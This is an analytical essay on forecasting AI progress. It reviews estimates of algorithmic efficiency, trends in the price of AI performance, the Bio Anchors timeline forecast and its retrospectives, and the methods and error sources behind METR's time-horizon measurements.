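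For forecasting, the proposed cause of the gap matters more than its size. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency rises every year that developers build larger models, even if nobody invents anything. With compute growing 4.1x a year, an advantage proportional to the cube root of compute grows 1.6x a year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same algorithm. Measured against an LSTM, the series gains 63% a year in efficiency, so the compute needed halves every 17 months. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold.

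A forecaster who treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent will then overestimate growth in effective compute if spending slows. In the cube-root example, with training compute growing 5x a year, algorithms appear to add 0.77 doublings a year to the 2.32 from compute. If compute growth drops to 2x a year, the contribution from algorithms falls to 0.33 doublings. Effective compute then doubles every 9 months, but a forecaster who kept the old algorithmic rate would predict a doubling every 6.8 months.

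Ho and colleagues had themselves warned that some innovations might do little for small models, and noted that nothing in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also tested versions of their model in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred one. Because the observational data fit both accounts about equally well, the experiments deserve more weight on this point than their small scale might suggest.

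### Catching up and moving the frontier

A falling compute requirement measures catch-up progress, which is how much easier it becomes to reach a capability level that someone has already reached. Forecasting the most capable future systems requires the rate of frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the largest training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* makes a similar distinction between the fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability and the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. Direct comparisons between models gave very wide ranges for both, with estimates of the second running from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's capability scale.

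Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year* suggests a rate that would halve the compute required about every two months. Progress at the frontier could still be much slower. Developers of small models can use distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger and better one, but the developer of the largest model gains less from this because it has no better model to distil. The catch-up rate is the right one for estimating when a small company could match today's best system, but it would give dates that are too early in a forecast of the best system's future abilities.

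Byrnes makes a related argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the post that converted three similar-looking estimates to halving times of six to eight months. He accepts the estimate that the cost of running a model falls 3x a year, but thinks distillation explains most of it. He attributes Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time mainly to the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe. The third estimate, 4x a year, was a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who contrasted it with the 1.68x a year in a 2020 paper by his team, equivalent to a halving every 16 months.

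Byrnes objects that 4x a year for seven years would come to a 16,000-fold gain. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer itself, have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Amodei gave 4x only as the current rate, so the total could be smaller. Byrnes considers this possibility but still thinks Amodei's view implies at least a 3,000-fold gain. Amodei's figure also includes gains from running a model more efficiently on its hardware, which Byrnes's estimate leaves out.

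One of Byrnes's examples shows how much an efficiency estimate depends on what the analyst counts. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open-source project called nanochat reached the same score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better learning algorithms by 5, and tuning to the hardware by 2.5.

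| What counts as progress | Gain over seven years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including cheaper hardware | 600x | 9 months |
| Everything except hardware | 100x | 13 months |
| Learning algorithms and tuning | 12.5x | 23 months |
| Learning algorithms only | 5x | 36 months |

The split is a rough guess by someone who says he is not an expert in training language models. But with any similar split, one pair of systems would still support halving times that differ by a factor of four.

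### The falling price of AI performance

Prices are easier to observe than training compute, and they have fallen faster than most estimates of efficiency suggest. Roodman's report for Epoch AI, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is 13x a year, or a halving every 3.2 months.

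The summary of the report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives a much steeper example. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall in price, slightly less than the 750-fold fall implied by these rounded prices. At 13x a year, the price would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

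Both figures can be right because prices do not fall at a constant rate. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of achieving that score falls 66% a quarter, or 75x a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year. The 13x average combines scores that models reached recently with scores they reached long ago, whereas the GPQA example covers only the first 18 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

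This explains only part of the difference, because the decline slows during the 18 months. If it slows steadily from 66% to 32% a quarter over two years, the price falls about 140-fold in the first 18 months. At a constant 75x a year, it would have fallen 650-fold, close to the observed figure. The GPQA decline was therefore steep even for a newly reached score. Rates also vary between tests, from 7–10x a year for games to 16–19x for mathematics, and any single pair of models can be far from the average.

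Earlier studies found an even wider spread. *The Price of Progress* (2025), the source of the 3x figure that Byrnes accepts, cites an Epoch AI analysis in which prices fell by 10x to 1,000x a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites another study's estimates of 24.5x a year for the mathematics test MATH 500 and 3.23x for AIME 2024. The paper's own 3x is lower than most of these because it removes the effect of cheaper hardware and covers only open models, where competition leaves less room for a price premium.

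In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used the posted prices of 3,208 models rather than the lowest cost of reaching a given score. The price of an unchanged model fell by only 0.10 log points a year, a halving every seven years. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year (2.1x), a halving every 11 months. This is slower than Roodman's 13x, probably in part because the cheapest offer falls in price faster than the typical one. Zhu's adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the estimated fall.

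Zhu found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Buyers pay for all the intermediate text that reasoning models write, and the amount of text per task grew faster than its unit price fell. Roodman's figures show that buyers can still save a great deal if they keep the same standard and switch to the cheapest model that meets it, but Zhu's result suggests that many buyers have not seen such savings.

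None of these price trends can substitute for algorithmic efficiency in a timeline model. If a forecaster multiplies 5x annual growth in training compute by a 13x annual price trend, effective compute appears to double every two months, compared with just over three months at Ho and colleagues' rate. That calculation counts cheaper chips twice, because they both lower prices and help developers afford larger training runs. It also treats shrinking profit margins and distillation as if they made the next frontier model easier to train.

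## Bio Anchors and one misjudged rate

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called Bio Anchors, is Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a median date of about 2050, which by 2026 was later than most serious forecasts. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames the late date mainly on one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra did set that rate far too low, but correcting it moves the forecast less than Alexander suggests. Nobody can yet check the other main input, the compute that transformative AI requires.

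### Dividing a distance by a growth rate

Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when computers would perform as many operations a second as a brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Cotra instead asked how much compute developers would need to train a system with a brain's abilities, and when they could afford it. She made six estimates of the requirement, mostly based on biological reference points, or anchors. For each, she also assumed how quickly and how far better algorithms would lower the requirement.

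| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Assumed halving time | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10^28 FLOP | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100x |
| Genome: a model with as much information as human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000x |
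| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000x |
| Evolution: the computation of all animal brains in history | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000x |

The horizon here, unlike METR's time horizon, is how far ahead the system must learn to plan, and longer horizons require more training compute. Cotra spread her probability across the anchors and, according to Epoch AI, reserved 10% of it in case all of them were much too low.

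The wait is then the gap between the largest existing training run and the requirement, divided by the growth rate of effective compute. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was near 10^35, so the gap was about twelve orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's best-guess calculation gave a 46% chance that developers could afford the necessary compute by 2050, and that she named 2050 as her own median. Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives the model's results as a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

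### From 16 months to two or three years

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classifiers. She had two other figures for comparison. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of linear programming problems had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, summarised the results of a 2013 study of six other fields as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

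She then lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, for reasons that Alexander quotes. Large groups of researchers had worked directly on image classification and linear programming, which have clear measures of success, but nobody could work directly on the cost of training a transformative model because none existed. Progress would have to come through other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

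These arguments were reasonable, but they supported only the direction of the adjustment. Cotra acknowledged that she chose its size by judgement, and she expected many readers to choose differently. Of the model's four main components, she wrote, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress."

In the same paper, Hernandez and Brown's translation comparison implied a faster rate, a halving every six months. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on the retrospective, notes that their other results outside image classification gave halving times from 25 days to six months. Those comparisons covered short periods and few systems, so Cotra had grounds for preferring the seven-year series, but they mostly concerned transformers working on harder tasks.

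### Twelve orders of magnitude at two speeds

Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements, using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 while updating a successor to Bio Anchors. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who wrote the successor, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year, but Epoch AI's data implied 10.7x. They assumed algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year, a halving every 32 months, while the measured rate was about 3x, a halving every seven and a half months. Their assumption for growth in training compute was closer, at about 2.8x a year compared with a measured 3.6x.

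The table shows how long twelve orders of magnitude take at a constant rate as the inputs change.

| Inputs | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.6x a year | 6.5 months | 21.6 years |
| Algorithms at the published 16-month halving | 4.7x | 5.4 months | 18.0 years |
| Algorithms at 3x a year | 8.3x | 3.9 months | 13.0 years |
| Algorithms at 3x and compute at the measured rate | 10.7x | 3.5 months | 11.7 years |

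The wait falls from about 22 years to 12, and algorithms account for 8.5 of those ten years. Cotra's lengthening of the published figure accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5, so copying the figure unchanged would have removed less than half of the error. The other 4.9 years come from the figure itself, which Hernandez and Brown measured on a task where progress was unusually slow.

A 22-year wait from 2020 ends in 2042, ten years before the model's median of 2052. Effective compute would have to grow only 2.4x a year on average to increase by twelve orders of magnitude by 2052. Cotra expected growth to slow because the world economy would limit spending and algorithms would approach the largest total reductions in her table. The constant-rate calculation shows how much the growth rate matters, but it does not reproduce her forecast.

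The measured 3x a year is also less certain than the comparison suggests. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments imply 2.1x, which would make the wait 13.7 years instead of 11.7. Byrnes estimates about 30% a year for core learning algorithms alone, the same rate Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson. But that definition is too narrow for Bio Anchors, because Cotra's halving time should include everything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less training compute, including better data. By most estimates, her rate was too slow under this broader definition.

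### Where the date of 2030 comes from

Davidson's model, published through Open Philanthropy in 2023, added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. In the model, as AI systems automate more tasks, they attract investment and speed up research, including on AI. Davidson estimated that a system able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to perform 20% of them. Alexander gives the model's median as 2043. Crox used the model's interactive version, which put full automation of the economy at about 2040.

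Alexander writes that when Crox recalculated the model with Epoch AI's numbers, the date became 2030. He doesn't mention that Crox, besides updating the growth rates, cut the compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | Late 2034 |
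| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The new growth rates bring the date forward by five or six years, and the lower requirement brings it forward by about eight. The 2030 figure is the mean of three further scenarios that Crox built outside the interactive model, with growth slowing in most of them. The scenarios gave dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and by late 2026 the earliest already looked wrong.

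Crox described the new growth rates as uncontroversial and the lower requirement as more debatable. For the lower requirement, he assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude, so those systems were a little over five short of full automation. The 2.5% is a guess within a range of 1% to 10%, and Crox acknowledged that it was hard to support with data. The 2030 date depends on that guess as well as on the corrected rates.

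Crox's growth rates also differ from Alexander's. He puts the original model's growth at about 2.5x a year and the updated figure at about 12x, while Alexander gives 3.6x and 10.7x. At Crox's rates, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years under the original model and 11 years under the update, so the correction is 19 years, compared with ten using Alexander's rates. Almost all of that difference comes from their disagreement about what the original model assumed.

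### Could the requirement be the larger error?

Alexander argues that the choice of anchor made little difference. He says the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the median, and that differences between horizons matter little over a range of twelve orders of magnitude. But the short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 3.6x a year would take 12.6 years to cover that gap, which is longer than the 8.5 years from algorithmic progress.

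Critics of the retrospective also object that if a method produces estimates at both extremes that nobody believes, the extremes cancelling out is no reason to trust the estimate in the middle.

Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422* as new to him. To turn the brain's computation into a requirement for 2020, Cotra had to estimate how much less efficient that year's algorithms were than the brain, and she chose about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the energy efficiency of a computer chip. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

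The model also assumes that algorithms improve, so an estimate that fits 2000 as well as 2020 is uncertain by much more than one order of magnitude in either direction. Over those 20 years, algorithmic progress comes to two or three orders of magnitude at Cotra's own halving times of two to three years, and four and a half at the published halving time of 16 months. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals that have similar numbers of neurons, which would tie the estimate more closely to 2020.

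Even so, the starting efficiency is unlikely to explain the whole difference. At 3.6x a year, an error of one order of magnitude moves the date by 1.8 years, so removing ten years would take an error of five and a half orders, or about 300,000-fold. The requirement as a whole could be off by that much, since the anchors span thirteen orders, but no one will know until someone builds transformative AI. The growth rate is the input that later data could test, and the data showed it was wrong, but it is not necessarily the largest error.

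Cotra's revision suggests that inputs other than the rate of algorithmic progress could also move the date by ten years. In August 2022 she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She listed about five changes, none of which simply raised that rate, and attributed them mostly to further thought and discussion rather than to events.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests, less charitably, that social pressure may have settled the date in advance, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander disagrees, because Cotra had so little research on algorithmic progress to choose from in 2020 and most of her other inputs turned out well. He credits her with predicting the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. Ngo's suggestion is hard to test, but the 2022 revision shows that the model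 had enough adjustable inputs to make such an adjustment possible.

### Who saw the problem in advance?

The blogger Nostalgebraist's main objection was that Bio Anchors essentially assumed Moore's law would continue for decades, after which there would be enough compute for almost any requirement. Alexander replies that this did not matter much, because human-level AI seems on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Nostalgebraist also pointed out that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things. He took this as a reason to trust the dates less, but did not notice that correcting the error would make them earlier.

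Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the evaluation group Apollo Research, came closest. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (Hobbhahn, 2022) gives 2025 to 2040 as the most likely period for transformative AI. With two more years of data, Hobbhahn expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had. He also pointed out that Cotra's model treated the halving times for compute prices and algorithms as single fixed values, which made its range of dates too narrow.

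Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the method entirely. He distrusted the anchors and expected someone to find a different way of using compute before the 2050s. He was right that 2050 was too late, but he and Alexander disagree about whether his reason was right. Alexander sees no paradigm change since 2020 and considers reasoning models too small a change to count. Yudkowsky replied that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change he had meant, and that he had deliberately not described them in public.

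The unpublished idea counts for little as a prediction, but Yudkowsky's published critique did contain a testable claim. He wrote that even a modest innovation within deep learning would invalidate the forecast if it made costs halve faster than every two years. Costs did fall faster than that, even in estimates that cover only the years before reasoning models.

### Why the adjustable inputs did not reveal the risk

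Cotra published a spreadsheet in which readers could change every input, and she discussed which ones mattered most in interviews such as AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The model gave a wide range of dates, with a tenth of its probability before 2031 and a lot after 2050, but most of that spread came from the compute requirement. The halving time for each anchor was a single number, so the range allowed almost nothing for an error in it.

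A distribution over halving times would have helped only if it was wide enough. If compute grows 2.8x a year and the distance is twelve orders of magnitude, the halving times that Cotra cited, 13 to 36 months, give waits of 17 to 22 years. The rate that Epoch AI later measured lies outside that range of halving times. Including the six-month translation result shortens the fastest wait to 11.5 years, which would have put a date around 2032 within the model's central case. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial. It might have, but an analyst who varied the halving time only between two and four years would have seen the date move by about three years and concluded that algorithmic progress was a minor input.

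The limits on total progress made the risk even harder to see. For the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra allowed algorithms to reduce the requirement by at most a factor of 1,000. At her two-year halving time, algorithms reach that limit after 20 years. At 3x a year, they reach it after a little over six, and from then on only training compute grows. If progress stops abruptly at the limit, twelve orders of magnitude take 20.3 years at either rate, so a reader who corrected the halving time but not the limit would have got the same date.

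At least one reader got a much earlier date from the spreadsheet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, recalls going through each input at the time, replacing the values he disagreed with, and arriving at a median of about 2030. A sceptic replied that if a model can give 2030 or 2050 equally well, its users must be choosing inputs to match their intuitions. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, which had previously favoured a date around 2050.

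## How AI time horizons are measured

Bio Anchors based its forecast date on the compute that developers could afford. Since 2025 many forecasters have instead extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure what AI systems can do. METR estimates each horizon in several steps, each of which can introduce errors. Most of the known errors raise or lower all the horizons together without changing the doubling time. The errors that do change it mostly involve the longest tasks, because the newest systems' horizons depend on those tasks.

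### From human times to a success curve

TH1.1, the version of METR's task suite introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR sets a task's human time by having software engineers make about four timed attempts and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the human time is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

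Each AI system then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original tasks is roughly 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR considers time horizons meaningless for a benchmark on which more than half of the systems have a slope below 0.25.

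With a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time of task | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, which here is 12 minutes. In general, it equals h / 2^(1.39/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

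METR's program chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The 80% horizon is calculated from these two parameters rather than measured separately, as Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, explained in a January 2026 note for METR, *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. If a system gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can flatten and its 80% horizon can fall. Kwa also estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every system's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

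### From success curves to a doubling time

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes METR's method as having two stages. The first produces a horizon for each system, and the second uses ordinary least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first stage does not use release dates, so its curve-fitting does not assume exponential growth.

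Suppose three systems, released a year apart, have measured horizons of 8, 32 and 128 minutes. The table shows how different errors affect the doubling time.

| Error in the measurements | Corrected horizons (minutes) | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 32, 128 | 6 months |
| All twice too high | 4, 16, 64 | 6 months |
| Only the middle one twice too high | 8, 16, 128 | 6 months |
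| Only the last one twice too high | 8, 32, 64 | 8 months |

Where an error falls in the record therefore matters as much as its size. Ordinary least squares also gives every system the same weight, however uncertain its horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, counts as much as a system whose horizon METR knows to within a factor of two.

### Errors that shift every horizon

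Several of METR's conventions mainly affect the level of the horizons rather than their doubling time. Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen the human times by about 25%, according to Kwa. Timing the best engineers at AI companies, who would have been faster than the skilled professionals METR used, would have produced shorter horizons. Switching from a 50% to an 80% success rate divides all the horizons by about the same factor if the systems have similar slopes, and METR reports very similar trends at both rates.

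The kind of work makes a much larger difference. Kwa reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. Even if both grew at the same pace, a forecaster who applied the software horizon to visual computer use would predict milestones five to seven doubling times too early.

METR also leaves out failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes. An attempt that fails after six hours may still be evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 accounted for failed attempts, which raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the smallest increase applied to the oldest system and the largest to the newest, the correction would add only a fifth of a doubling to the growth over the whole record.

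The reanalysis also included two kinds of uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. METR has only a few successful attempts at many tasks, and only estimated times for others. Including this uncertainty widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, but the doubling time still changed by less than 10%.

Kwa argues that this result is expected because the human times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Over that range, even an error that grows with task length has little effect on the long-run trend. If METR had measured the shortest tasks correctly but increasingly overestimated longer ones, up to twofold for the longest, the true span would be 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 7 months should have been 7.6 months.

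Kwa also writes that it makes little difference whether the horizon of GPT-2, the earliest system in the record, was half a second or three seconds. This is true only of the long-run trend. In a fit to a dozen systems spaced evenly between 2019 and 2025, a sixfold error in the first system's horizon changes the growth rate by a little under a tenth, or about 0.16 doublings a year.

### Why the newest systems are hardest to measure

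A strong system passes most of the tasks in the suite, so few results show where its success rate drops to 50%, and the estimate of that point depends largely on the fitted slope. If a system succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 and almost 14 hours with a slope of 0.5.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own program mistakenly included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes that made every curve too shallow. Alexander Barry described the consequences later that month in a note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend too steep. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

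Occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. The logistic formula gives a strong system a near-certain chance of passing a task that takes a few seconds, so each failure strongly affects the fit. To show the size of this effect, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

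Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of two. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent systems, and generally had less effect on older ones. The version that best predicted held-out tasks used one slope for all systems, which suggests that there are too few results to estimate a separate slope for each.

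### A few tasks can decide a horizon

About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public. Leaving them out usually changes a system's 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%, but it lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five TH1.1 tasks taken from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of the five, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its attempts, compared with at most half for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5. Barry considers the scores legitimate because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and because Opus 4.6 is particularly good at this kind of optimisation work.

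The growth rate between these two systems also depends on whether the public tasks are included. With all tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months, a doubling time of 2 months. With only the private tasks, the doubling time is almost 5 months, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stays near 5 hours.

The original suite had even fewer tasks at the lengths that mattered in 2025. The forum writer shash42 (2025) pointed out in *how to game the metr plot* that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long. Repeated attempts do not make up for this shortage. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at the same task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight different tasks.

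Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. The choice of tasks can change the trend's slope as well as its level. When METR moved to TH1.1, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, so the trend became steeper without any change in the systems.

### Noise in the human times

Barry also estimated that about 80% of METR's individual timed human attempts are within a factor of three of the true time, and that 80% of its expert estimates are within a factor of four.

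Random errors of this size make systems that pass the longest tasks look more capable than they are, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times METR overestimated. Barry tested this in two ways. Capping all human times at eight hours reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by 10% to 15%. The other method, SIMEX, involves adding increasing amounts of artificial noise to the data, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to zero noise. It lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had no substantial effect on systems before Opus 4.5. Barry warns against relying on the exact figure. In the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%.

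In the original paper's sensitivity analysis, random noise in the human times had little effect on the trend. Both results can be right, because no system was then close to completing the longest tasks in the suite.

Barry does not report new doubling times. The table roughly estimates how these corrections could change doubling times, assuming that each applies in full to the newest system and not at all to the oldest. It compares only those two systems, first over a record of 12 doublings in seven years, then over one of 6 doublings in two years. A line fitted to many systems would change less if only the newest system's time horizon were wrong.

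| Correction | Change in the newest horizon | 7-month doubling time becomes | 4-month doubling time becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping human times at 8 hours | −15% | 7.1 months | 4.2 months |
| Removing the regularization mistake | −20% | 7.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Adjusting for noise | −36% | 7.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Private tasks only | −40% | 7.5 months | 4.6 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | −55% | 7.8 months | 5.0 months |

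The last row uses 5 hours 20 minutes, which is Barry's lowest figure for Opus 4.6 under METR's usual curve and is close to the bottom of METR's 95% interval. Even that correction lengthens the seven-month doubling time by only about a tenth, but it lengthens the four-month doubling time by about a quarter, enough to delay a target eight doublings away by almost eight months.

### Long tasks that nobody has timed

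A consistent error in the lengths of the longest tasks is harder to handle than random noise. In his note, Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that most of the longer tasks have no human measurements. If METR consistently misjudged their length, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Cotra, who also works at METR, gives the same reason for treating the newest horizons as much noisier than those of 2025.

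Kwa writes that time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, doubling every 3.5 months. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks twofold, the real rise would have been threefold, doubling every 5.7 months. The same error would barely change the trend since 2019, so it is a reason to doubt the recent acceleration more than the long-run growth.

METR could instead be underestimating the newest horizons and the recent growth rate. If its stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical engineer. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility and asked METR for the data needed to do so. Counting only successful attempts, as METR does, could also make the times too short, because slower engineers are more likely to give up on a long task. Until someone has timed more people on long tasks, it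 is hard to say whether METR's estimate of the recent growth rate is too high or too low.

### Comparing systems with human reliability

The definition of a time horizon can change the doubling time even if every measurement is correct. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. Human success rates fall as tasks get longer, so the reliability a system needs also falls. By this definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period.

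Comparing AI systems with people is a sensible way to estimate when AI will match human performance. But the result depends heavily on how often people fail, and METR's engineers often failed for irrelevant reasons. If such failures are more common on long tasks, the human standard is too low on the tasks used to compare the newest systems, and the 1.9-month doubling time is too short. METR's fixed success rate avoids this problem, so it is the better basis for a growth rate.

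### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis found that task difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. They used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates from the same set of answers. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed any smooth curve that never falls, and the curve they found was close to straight outside the 2 to 30 minute range.

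They compared two versions of their model with Barry's best fit, which used a shared slope, on task families left out of the fitting. Both versions beat it on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new horizon was outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves were almost the same.

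The effect on the doubling time depends on the measurement window. The affected systems mostly date from around the release of GPT-4 in 2023. They fall near the middle of a record that starts in 2019, where errors have little influence on the slope, but at the beginning of a window that starts in 2023, where errors have much more influence.

Because of the flat stretch, a doubling can also reflect little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from a 4-minute to a 15-minute horizon, which is almost two doublings, involved only a small improvement in success rates at any task length.

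Overall, METR's trend still seems to track ability well. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. Because of its straight-line assumption, METR may therefore have measured general ability on the suite, expressed in minutes, rather than a literal time horizon.

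This supports using the plot to follow progress, but it makes a target such as "one month of human work" harder to interpret. Converting ability into a task length requires knowing how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and no TH1.1 task is longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship should stay nearly straight beyond that length. If it flattens again, horizons could grow from days to weeks with little gain in ability. If it steepens, the same growth could take much longer than the past doubling time implies.

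## Seven months, four months or three and a half

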